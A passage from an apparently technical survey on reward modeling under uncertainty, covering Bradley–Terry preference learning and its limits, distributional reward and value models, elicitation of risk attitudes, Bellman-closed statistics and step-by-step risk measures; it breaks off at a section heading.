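These estimates could still be useful. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, made the penalty on drifting from the reference policy proportional to the variance of each response's reward. For each of several combinations of language model and reward model, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty. Average true reward varied less among the policies trained with the variance-based penalty.

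This is weak evidence that the variances carried useful information. In most of the experiments, a language model gave a range of scores for each response, and the researchers took the midpoint of that range as the true reward. In the algorithm as written, a range 10 points wide has a variance of 100/12, or 8.3, which makes the penalty 8.3 times as strong as the ordinary one. Policies under a stronger penalty stay closer to the same starting point, so they would vary less even if the variances were arbitrary.

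*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* has a better test, because it compares methods at equal limits on drift. Its method subtracts a baseline from each reward and divides the result by the variance across an ensemble of 20 reward models. An uncertain score then has little influence in either direction. The alternative is to subtract a multiple of the variance, which counts against any uncertain response, good or bad. The researchers scored the trained policies with a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, and estimated the probability that a policy ends up worse than its starting point:

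| Training reward | Pythia 1.4B, tight limit | Pythia 1.4B, loose limit | Qwen2.5 7B, tight limit | Qwen2.5 7B, loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Centered score divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance made almost no difference, while dividing by it helped a lot on the larger model. Subtracting more of the variance doesn't seem to help. In a simulated choice among 50 options, the result was worse than the starting policy 16.3% of the time with plain optimization, 5.5% when dividing by the variance, and 29.1% when subtracting the full variance.

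Disagreement within an ensemble can make training safer even though no outcome loss trained the amount of disagreement. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that reward estimates scatter around the true reward, which isn't the case when all the reward models make the same mistake. If the training labels consistently overrate confident-sounding answers, every model learns to overrate them. The variance then stays small, and dividing by it pushes the policy harder toward the mistake.

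## What preference comparisons reveal and what they hide

The reward models in most of these experiments learned from preference comparisons. Each comparison is a pass/fail outcome, since a response either wins or loses. Training on these comparisons can therefore teach a model the probability that raters prefer one response to another. A developer who wants to know anything else, such as how much better a response is or how much raters disagree about it, has to infer it from that probability and an added assumption.

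### The Bradley–Terry loss

For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This loss is binary cross-entropy, with $\sigma$ of the score difference as the predicted probability. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, a score difference of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, minimizes the loss. If all raters agree, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so only regularization or the end of training limits the difference.

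The loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to every score on one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The data therefore don't determine whether a score of 5 on one prompt is better than a score of 3 on another. The scale also has no meaningful zero, and a difference of 1.39 can separate two dangerous responses or two excellent ones.

A single score per response also forces the log-odds to add up. If D beats E and E beats F, the log-odds of D over F must be the sum of the other two. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example where they don't:

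| Pair | Share of raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 60% | 47% |
| D and F | 60% | 73% |
| E and F | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds are 0.4 for D over E, 0.4 for D over F and 2.0 for E over F. In a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add, so D over F would have to be 2.4. The best fit ranks E above D, even though most raters prefer D to each of the others.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain what training finds in such cases. Up to constants, the expected loss is the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the dataset. Training therefore finds the closest fit to the true probabilities, but which fit is closest depends on the comparisons the developer collected. The fit in the example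 above assumes equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. If the dataset contained twice as many comparisons of D with E, D would rank first, even though the raters' preferences were unchanged.

### Strength of preference

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that leaves the grants out, by 1 unit of utility, and 20% prefer an answer that includes them, by 10 units. The answer that includes the grants has higher average utility, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units.

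If raters always choose what they prefer, 80% of the labels favor leaving the grants out. The labels would be the same if the minority preferred including them by only 1 unit, and then leaving them out really would be better on average, by 0.6 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no algorithm can always recover how options rank by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

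Noise in the raters' choices helps a little. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, so that a rater with a small preference often picks the answer they like less. The majority then chooses its favorite only 73% of the time, and the overall share for leaving the grants out drops to 58.5%. But the share would also be 58.5% if every rater preferred that answer by 0.34 units. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this ambiguity remains whenever there are at least two types of rater and choice probabilities depend continuously on utility differences, unless the data include some information about who the raters are.

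With a single rater, noisy comparisons contain information about the strength of preferences. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that they are more informative than noise-free comparisons, which give only an order. This result relies on infinitely repeated comparisons and on the exact form of the noise. If people make mistakes for reasons other than the options being close in value, the inferred strengths are wrong.

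In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores measures how reliably raters prefer one to the other, which is a poor guide to how much the improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Raters would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the model gives both improvements about the same value.

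This matters even if only one person's preferences count, because a policy has to trade off performance on some prompts against performance on others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of DPO, 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had accepted worse results on some prompts for better results on others, without any data on which ones mattered.

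### Borda count

When raters differ, comparison training ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for datasets that compare all pairs equally often. Leaving out regularization, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the score $\hat u(a)$ is zero when

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(c)\big)=\sum_c p(a,c),$$

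where $p(a,c)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $c$. The fitted model therefore reproduces each response's total win rate. A higher score means a higher total on the left, so the scores have the same order as the win rates. In Xing's example, D wins 60% of its comparisons and E wins 64%, which is why E comes first.

If raters choose without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile, because each rater ranks it among all the alternatives and training averages the ranks. Very strong preferences therefore count for little more than ordinary ones. The rank-based rewards of Matrenok and colleagues similarly ignore how bad the worst responses are. *The Sign Estimator*, an ICML paper on differing preferences, also finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that limiting the influence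 of strong preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the raters with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite last.

The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, apart from a mild technical condition. It can fail if some responses divide people more than others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of rater, who judge summaries of different lengths:

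| Type of rater | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but Bradley–Terry raters prefer it to each of the others 50.3% of the time, so comparison training ranks it first.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. This could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

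Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize average utility across raters. They start from the fact that comparisons determine each type's utilities only up to a constant. These constants don't affect the ranking by average utility, but they do affect a rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off type, since adding a constant to one type's utilities can change which type is worst off. The same objection applies to a tail average across raters, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-served 5% of users needs utilities with a common zero, which comparisons don't supply. Shirali and colleagues concede that combining people's interests is a social question as well as a technical one.

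Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility. If each rater provides one comparison, every method has some population for which the best achievable average utility is at least

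$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

times what the method achieves. At $\beta=5$ this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average. For large $\beta$, the guarantee for standard comparison training is at best about half as good, and it can be far worse when the policy must also stay close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, matches the lower bound. These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less.

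### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should report a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. If $a$ beats $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility levels. The spread is meant to represent *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater is.

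The first test used a simple artificial problem in which each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$ for everyone. From 0.8 up, it is $2a$ for half of the raters and 0 for the rest. The average utility is always $a$, so the best alternative is 1. But 1 wins only 55% of its comparisons, while an alternative just below 0.8 wins 90%. Ordinary comparison training scored alternatives according to their win rates. The distributional model correctly predicted a large spread in utility above 0.8.

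The main experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Raters judged about half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

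| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by bad case | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Utility levels, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
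| Utility levels, ranked by bad case | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "bad case" is the 1% quantile of utility, or the 99% quantile of harm if harm is defined as negative utility. In the best version, ranking by the bad case roughly halved the standard model's jailbreak rate and lowered accuracy by two points. Hidden context also accounted for more of the variation in estimated utility when the models were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the mean-and-spread version, the input explained 0.89 of the variation with helpfulness data alone, 0.77 with harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 with both.

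The reported spread was useful, but the loss doesn't fully determine it. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the spread has no unit. If two responses have the same mean, the formula gives 50% whatever their standard deviations, and only comparisons with other responses can show which of the two divides people. The formula also treats the two utilities as independent draws, although one rater judges both. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open under what conditions the learned distribution is accurate. Even an accurate distribution would describe only how raters differ in their judgement of a text, so it could show little spread for a response that everyone likes but that has a 2% chance of disaster.

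### What an even split can mean

Suppose raters split evenly between two responses. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that would produce the same data:

| Cause of the even split | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, disagrees | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
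| Half of the raters always prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and the form forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The three cases call for different responses. A developer could average out the noise in the first, personalize the model in the second, and ask for more information in the third. No test can distinguish the cases if each anonymous rater makes only one forced choice.

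This is the two-coin problem with raters in place of coins, and repeated labels again help. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, if each label counts as 1 or −1, the rate of disagreement between different raters minus the rate for one rater asked twice equals half the variance between raters' average labels. A "no preference" option separates the third case from the other two. Saravanan and colleagues tested the proposal only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per pair. Real datasets typically have one comparison per pair, according to Whitfill and Slocum.

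Xing adds another explanation for an even split, which is that raters didn't notice the difference. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another are

$$\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that a rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the rater gives to this pair, and $\eta$ is a habit, such as favoring confident answers. A comparison can be close to 50/50 because $\Delta$ is small or because $\beta$ is. A factual error buried in a fluent answer belongs to the second kind, and a Bradley–Terry model treats it as unimportant.

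Uneven attention alone can produce the reversal in Xing's example. Let the true values of D, E and F be 2, 1 and 0, with no habits. If attention is 0.4 for D and E, 0.2 for D and F, and 2 for E and F, the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, as before. Raters tend to choose the better response in every pair, but training still ranks E above D.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. If labelers are a tenth as attentive, detecting which response is better takes about 100 times as many comparisons, even when the developer knows that the labelers have no habits. When the developer doesn't know this, Xing shows that any set of true values can fit the data perfectly given suitable habits, so comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and habit.

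Xing also checked human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and found that the log-odds fail to add up by more than chance would explain. This shows that no single set of scores fits the votes. It is weaker evidence for limited attention, because a mixture of raters, each with consistent scores, can cause the same failure. Passing the test wouldn't prove that attention is even or that habits are absent. If all raters favor familiar formatting by a fixed amount, the log-odds add up even though the scores are biased.

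### Information that restores what comparisons lose

Each of these quantities becomes learnable with a suitable addition to the data:

| Added information | What it makes learnable | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of strength | average utility | ratings share a scale |
| Two labels from the same rater | lasting disagreement | the second label is independent |
| Labels from every type of rater | average utility | raters follow the same Bradley–Terry noise |
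| "No preference" option | share of raters without a preference | raters use the option honestly |
| One choice among three responses | distribution of preferences | utility is linear in known features |
| Choices between gambles | attitude to risk | raters accept the stated probabilities |

Ratings are graded outcomes, so a model trained on them with squared error learns the average rating, even when the ratings depend on context it can't see. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, then trained a model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses matched that amount. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements, which each took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one example, a rater valued replacing an error message with a real answer nearly 50 times as highly as getting a slightly more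 formal definition of "nuclear family". On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. Part of that gap may come from the difference in units, since Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, not money.

Money is a doubtful scale for comparing how much different people care about something. A low-income student may badly need the grant information and still offer less for it than a rich student would pay to avoid a minor annoyance. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also real differences in how much people care overall. Their theory avoids this problem because its target is the preferences of one person, the developer.

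A developer who knows the types of rater can also recover average utility by using labels from every type. Shirali and colleagues' method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose two types prefer one response by 2 units and a third prefers the other by 6. The second response has the higher average utility, but 59% of anonymous labels favor the first. When one rater of each type labels the pair independently, the odds multiply, so the odds of a unanimous vote for the second response rather than the first are $e^{6-2-2}=e^2$. The log-odds are 2, which is three times the average utility difference of 2/3.

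The method wastes most of the data, because only 1.6% of such triples are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that trains a policy directly must discard every disagreement. In their test with three simulated types, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, but they drew new labels for each pair until all types agreed. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores would use all the data but require more training and storage. Both approaches infer the strength of a preference from the noise in choices, so a type that chooses more carefully will seem to have stronger preferences.

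Asking raters for the best of three responses is an easier change. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that if half of the raters have exactly opposite preferences to the other half, every pair splits evenly, however strong the preferences are. Choices among three responses can reveal this division. For example, if half of the raters gain 3 units of utility with each step from a short to a medium to a long answer, and the other half lose 3, every pair splits 50/50. But when raters choose among all three, only 4.7% pick the medium answer, compared with 33.3% if nobody cared about length. Under a linear model of utility, and with varied enough responses, one such choice per rater identifies the whole distribution of preferences as the number of raters grows.

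Raters can also report that two responses are incomparable. A tie suggests that the responses are equal on every objective, while "incomparable" suggests that each is better on a different one. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) use this answer in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* to learn several utilities at once, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The extra information makes training harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four possible answers sensibly has a loss that is convex in the utility differences, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

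### Choices between gambles

None of these additions reveals a rater's attitude to risk. If raters compare harms that are certain to happen, they will all choose a harm of 0 over a harm of 2, and a harm of 2 over a harm of 100, whether they think a harm of 100 is 50 times as bad as a harm of 2 or 100,000 times as bad.

A choice between Response A, which always causes harm 2, and a gamble like Response B does distinguish them, if the rater knows the probabilities. Let $u$ be the rater's disutility, with $u(0)=0$ and $u(100)=1$. A rater who minimizes expected disutility finds a probability $p$ of harm 100, with no harm otherwise, as bad as a certain harm of 2 when $p=u(2)$. A developer can find this $p$ by raising the probability whenever the rater accepts the gamble and lowering it whenever the rater refuses.

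| Disutility of harm | Chance of harm 100 that is as bad as a certain harm of 2 |
|---|---|
| Proportional to harm | 1 in 50 |
| Proportional to harm squared | 1 in 2,500 |
| Exponential, as in entropic risk with $\gamma=0.1$ | about 1 in 100,000 |

Repeating this for other harm levels traces out the whole function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result that choices between gambles determine such a utility function except for its zero and its unit. Determining it exactly takes infinitely many choices, but *Preference Identification* (2018) gives fairly general conditions under which enough yes/no choices approximate a person's preferences as closely as desired. A developer can therefore use choices between gambles to get the judgement about severity needed before training a model on expected disutility.

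Learning the preferences of people who distort probabilities requires more varied questions. Suppose one rater's disutility is the square of the harm and they judge probabilities correctly, while another's disutility is proportional to the harm but they treat a probability $p$ as $\sqrt p$. Both find a 1 in 2,500 chance of harm 100 as bad as a certain harm of 2, and they agree about every gamble between no harm and a single level of harm. They disagree about a coin flip between harms of 60 and 100. The first rater finds it as bad as a certain harm of $\sqrt{0.5\times60^2+0.5\times100^2}\approx82.5$, and the second as bad as $60+40\sqrt{0.5}\approx88.3$. The first would therefore choose the coin flip over a certain harm of 85, and the second would choose the certain harm.

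*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) expresses doubt about basing a reward function on any formal theory of risk, because attitudes vary between users and situations. It suggests learning each user's attitude from behavior or feedback without such a theory. This avoids choosing between squared disutility and distorted probabilities, but it needs more data from each user. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) explains that the best long-run choice over many rounds maximizes the expected change in wealth if gains and losses add to it, but the expected change in the logarithm of wealth if they multiply it. A person can therefore look cautious simply because they expect the gamble to be repeated.

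A rater who compares two finished pieces of medical advice, A and B, sees no probabilities and has to guess what will follow from each. Choosing A could mean that the rater thinks B is likely to lead to disaster, or thinks a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible. The choice depends only on the product of the believed probability and the disutility. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) is about separating goals from beliefs in choices between unfinished sequences of events.

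Waiting to see what happens doesn't help if raters then compare single outcomes. If B turns out better than A 98% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model gives B a score 3.9 higher, even if the disaster in the remaining cases caused a harm of a million. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the same problem with lottery tickets, where a model based only on results can favor a bad decision that happened to pay off. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the design of the form influences which they judge. Cost models trained on comparisons also have this weakness. A developer could print the likely consequences and their probabilities next to each text so that raters choose between gambles, but those probabilities would have to come from outcome data.

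## Outcomes that arrive over many steps

An agent that repairs a company's software may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows whether it caused harm. Developers have two ways to train a model that estimates risk after every action. The first is to wait until the task is over and score each prediction against the total harm that followed it. That total is the outcome $Y$, and the model can learn the same quantities as it can for a single response.

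The second way is to update each prediction from the model's own prediction one step later. Let $V(s)$ be the mean remaining harm in state $s$, which records the situation so far. If the next step causes harm $c$ and leads to state $s'$, then

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\,[c+V(s')].$$

This is the Bellman equation. A model that predicts $V$ is a *value model*, and it can train with squared error against $c+V(s')$ before the task ends.

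The second way can save a lot of data. Suppose 50 starting points all lead to one state, where there is a 2% chance of harm 100, and the developer has 100 runs from each starting point. A developer who waits for the final outcomes has 100 per starting point, so each estimated mean has a standard error of 1.4. If the developer instead uses the shared state's prediction for every starting point, each estimate draws on all 5,000 outcomes, and the standard error is 0.2. But the second way doesn't work for every elicitable quantity.

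### Why medians fail

Suppose a task has a 40% chance of ending with no harm and a 60% chance of reaching a state with a median harm of 10. If that state always causes harm 10, then 60% of all runs end in harm 10, and the median at the start is 10. If the state causes harm 10 only 60% of the time and no harm otherwise, its median is still 10, but only 36% of all runs end in harm, so the median at the start is 0.

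The next-step medians and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula can compute the median at the start from them. The mean at the start can be computed from the next-step means and their probabilities. The later state has a mean of 10 in the first case and 6 in the second, and multiplying by 0.6 gives the correct means at the start, 6 and 3.6.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *Bellman closed* for the missing property. A set of quantities is Bellman closed if a single formula, valid in every environment, gives their values in one state from the harm at that step and the same quantities in the possible next states.

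Medians pass the mixture test for elicitability, but that test covers only distributions with the same median. Closedness must also hold when the next states have different medians, such as 0 and 10 here, and medians fail in that case.

### Which quantities have both properties

The variance alone isn't closed. All certain harms have variance 0, but an even mixture of 0 and 10 has variance 25, and an even mixture of 0 and 20 has variance 100. The mean and variance together are closed, because Brehmer's formula for the variance of a mixture uses only the means and variances of its parts. In the second version of the median example, the later state has mean 6 and variance 24. The start therefore has mean 3.6 and variance 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 6² = 23.04, the correct values for a 36% chance of harm 10.

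More generally, the averages of $Y, Y^2,\dots,Y^K$ are closed together for any $K$. Rowland and colleagues prove that, up to linear combinations, these are the only finite lists of averages $\mathbb{E}[h(Y)]$ that are closed when later harms are discounted (multiplied by a factor below 1 for each step of delay). This is because each step's harm $c$ shifts the total. The average of $(c+Y)^2=c^2+2cY+Y^2$ depends only on $c$ and the averages of $Y$ and $Y^2$. But the probability that $c+Y$ exceeds 50 is the probability that $Y$ exceeds $50-c$, so every possible $c$ adds a new threshold to the list.

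Two exceptions matter when there is no discounting. Entropic risk is closed because adding $c$ to an outcome $Y$ only multiplies its exponential by a constant, $e^{\gamma(c+Y)}=e^{\gamma c}e^{\gamma Y}$. And if all the harm comes at the end, as when a developer grades only finished responses, earlier steps add nothing to the outcome, so any average of a transformed outcome can be passed from step to step.

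*Bellman Unbiasedness* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite list of quantities that includes a quantile is closed, so adding more reports doesn't solve the problem. The median example suggests why. With a 0.4 chance of no harm, the median at the start is the later state's 1/6 quantile, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. With other probabilities, it is a different quantile of that state, so a formula that worked for every probability would need the state's whole distribution.

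| Quantity | Elicitable | Bellman closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes |
| Mean and variance together | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | only without discounting |
| Variance alone | no | no |
| Probability of harm above 50 | yes | no, unless all harm comes at the end |
| Quantile | yes | no |
| Quantile and tail average together | yes | no |
| Maximum | no | yes |

### Worst cases from sampled steps

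The maximum is closed because the worst case in a state is the largest value, over all possible next states, of $c$ plus the worst case in that next state. A developer who knows every possible next state, as in a board game, can work backward from the end and find the exact worst case without knowing any probabilities.

An agent that learns from experience sees only one next state at a time. Suppose the next state almost always has a worst case of 2, but has a one-in-a-million chance of having a worst case of 1,000,000. Training with squared error on the sampled values gives their average, which is about 3. A developer could instead keep the largest value seen so far, but after 1,000 visits that value would still be 2 with probability 99.9%. Cho and colleagues show that no function of a fixed number of sampled next states gives the right maximum on average. Changing the loss doesn't help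 either, since no loss elicits a maximum.

A running maximum also preserves mistakes. If a network overestimates the worst case in one state, the error passes back to every state that can lead there, and lower samples will never correct it.

### Approximating the whole distribution

Rowland and colleagues address this problem by turning the reported numbers back into a distribution before each update. They treat the model's quantiles at the next state as equally likely outcomes. The update adds the step's harm to each outcome, mixes the results over next states, and computes new quantiles from the mixture.

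This solves the median example with five quantiles, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the later state always causes harm 10, all five of its quantiles are 10, and the median at the start is 10. If it causes that harm only 60% of the time, its quantiles are 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. Two fifths of the 0.6 probability of reaching the later state then goes to 0, which brings the total probability of no harm to 0.64 and the median at the start to 0.

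The method for converting reported quantities into outcomes has to suit the quantity. When Rowland and colleagues treated expectiles as if they were outcomes, the learned distribution collapsed to a single point. For example, a coin flip between harms of 0 and 10 has 10%, 50% and 90% expectiles of 1, 5 and 9. If nothing else happens in earlier steps, the expectiles there should be the same. But treating 1, 5 and 9 as three equally likely outcomes gives expectiles of about 2.1, 5 and 7.9. After ten such updates they are about 4.8, 5 and 5.2, and the model has lost nearly all the risk. Rowland and colleagues avoid this by solving for a set of outcomes that has the reported expectiles. On 57 Atari games, an agent that did this with 11 expectiles had a substantially higher mean score than one with 200 quantile-like reports.

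An approximation can become as accurate as a developer likes if the model reports enough numbers, but the guarantee is weak. For $K$ quantiles, a discount factor $\gamma$ and step outcomes between $-R$ and $R$, Rowland and colleagues bound the average error by

$$\frac{2R(5-2\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2K}.$$

With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and 200 quantiles, the bound is 3.2, while the total can only range from −10 to 10. The bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Learned distributions are often much more accurate than the bound guarantees. But because it limits only the average error over all quantiles, the error could still be large in the few extreme quantiles that a safety developer cares about most.

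### Distributional value models for language models

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) applied quantile prediction to language-model training in *DVPO*. Each token is a step, after which the value model predicts 200 quantiles of future reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or science questions. The reward came from majority votes among the model's own answers, so it was sometimes wrong. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. PPO is a standard algorithm whose value model predicts only the mean.

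| Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.64% | 34.64% |
| PPO | 34.72% | 37.34% |
| Best of the other baselines | 36.75% | 37.72% |
| DVPO | 39.70% | 39.63% |

More than half of DVPO's five-point gain over PPO in mathematics comes from AIME24, a competition test with only 30 problems, where DVPO's accuracy was 56.67% and PPO's was 36.67%. In customer-service dialogues, DVPO scored 86.79%, compared with 85.20% for PPO and 86.26% for the starting model.

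These gains are evidence that a distributional value model can stabilize training on noisy rewards, but they don't show that the model learned the true quantiles. DVPO updates each quantile from a blend of the same quantile at the next token and the rewards that actually followed, with the proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, the target is the actual total reward, which is the same as waiting for the outcome. At $\lambda=0$, the update for the 50% level is the one that fails in the median example, where it would give 10 in both cases. Other terms in the loss are designed to narrow the low-reward tail, which is the high-harm tail if harm is negative reward, and widen the high-reward tail. The policy then trains only on the mean of the quantiles, and the benchmarks don't test the model's estimates of risk.

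### Applying a risk measure afresh at each step

A developer can also change the target so that updates from the next step are correct by definition. A *step-by-step* (or dynamic) risk measure applies an ordinary risk measure $\rho$ to the next step's harm plus the risk that remains afterward:

$$V(s)=\rho\big(c+V(s')\big).$$

If $\rho$ is elicitable, alone or with a second report, each sampled value of $c+V(s')$ can serve as an outcome in the loss that elicits $\rho$. The update that failed for the median is correct for the step-by-step median, which is 10 in both versions of the example.

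Applying $\rho$ step by step gives the same result as applying it to the total for the mean, and for entropic risk without discounting. For the tail average, the two results can be very different. Suppose a harm of 100 requires two unlucky steps in a row, each with a 5% chance. The harm occurs in 0.25% of runs, so the 95% tail average of total harm is 0.0025 × 100/0.05 = 5. Calculated step by step, the tail average after the first unlucky step is 100, because the harm occurs in all of the worst 5% of cases from there. The value at the start is also 100, because there is a 5% chance of reaching that state. If the harm required three unlucky steps, the tail average of the total would fall to 0.25, but the step-by-step value would still be 100.

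The step-by-step value can be less cautious than the tail average of total harm. Suppose a task leads with equal probability to one state where a harm of 4 is certain or another with a 25% chance of harm 10 and no harm otherwise. Averaging over the worst half of outcomes gives 4 in the first state and 5 in the second. The step-by-step value at the start is then 5, because the second state is the worse half of the possibilities. But the worst half of total harm averages (0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 4)/0.5 = 5.5. A limit on the step-by-step value therefore doesn't guarantee the same limit on the tail average of total harm.

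The value also depends on what counts as a step. If the developer recorded the two unlucky steps as one, the value would drop from 100 to 5, even though the agent would be the same. For a language model, a step could be a token, a sentence or a tool call, and each choice would give a different number.

The main argument for step-by-step measures is *time consistency*, which means that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. A policy that minimizes the tail average of total harm lacks this guarantee, so in some states it may take an action that looks wrong when the developer reassesses the remaining risk from there.

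Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, show both sides of this trade-off in finance. In their simulation, a trader sells a one-year option on four bank stocks, and a neural network trades the stocks daily, 252 times, to offset the risk. Zhang and Godin trained step-by-step policies with six versions of the joint loss for a quantile and tail average, and trained another policy on the tail average of total loss. At the 95% level, one step-by-step policy had a step-by-step risk of 137.47, which was 8.4 times the ordinary tail average for the policy trained on total loss. At the 99% level, the ratio was 18.5.

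They also measured the ordinary 95% tail average of final losses for all the policies, including on options with less time to run:

| Time until the option expires | Trained on total loss | Trained step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

Each kind of policy did better where it would be expected to, given its objective. The step-by-step policies' caution also lowered their average result to a loss of about 1.1 over the full year, compared with a gain of 0.2 for the other policy.

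Errors can build up over many steps. Zhang and Godin checked two of the value models against estimates from a slower method based on nested simulation. The model trained on a loss with a logarithmic term estimated the risk at 137.47, compared with 150.20 from the slower method. The other model, trained on a loss that responds less to extreme outcomes, estimated it at 108.21, compared with 153.82. The correct value minimizes both losses in expectation, but the models underestimated the risk by 8% and 30%.

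### Keeping a running total

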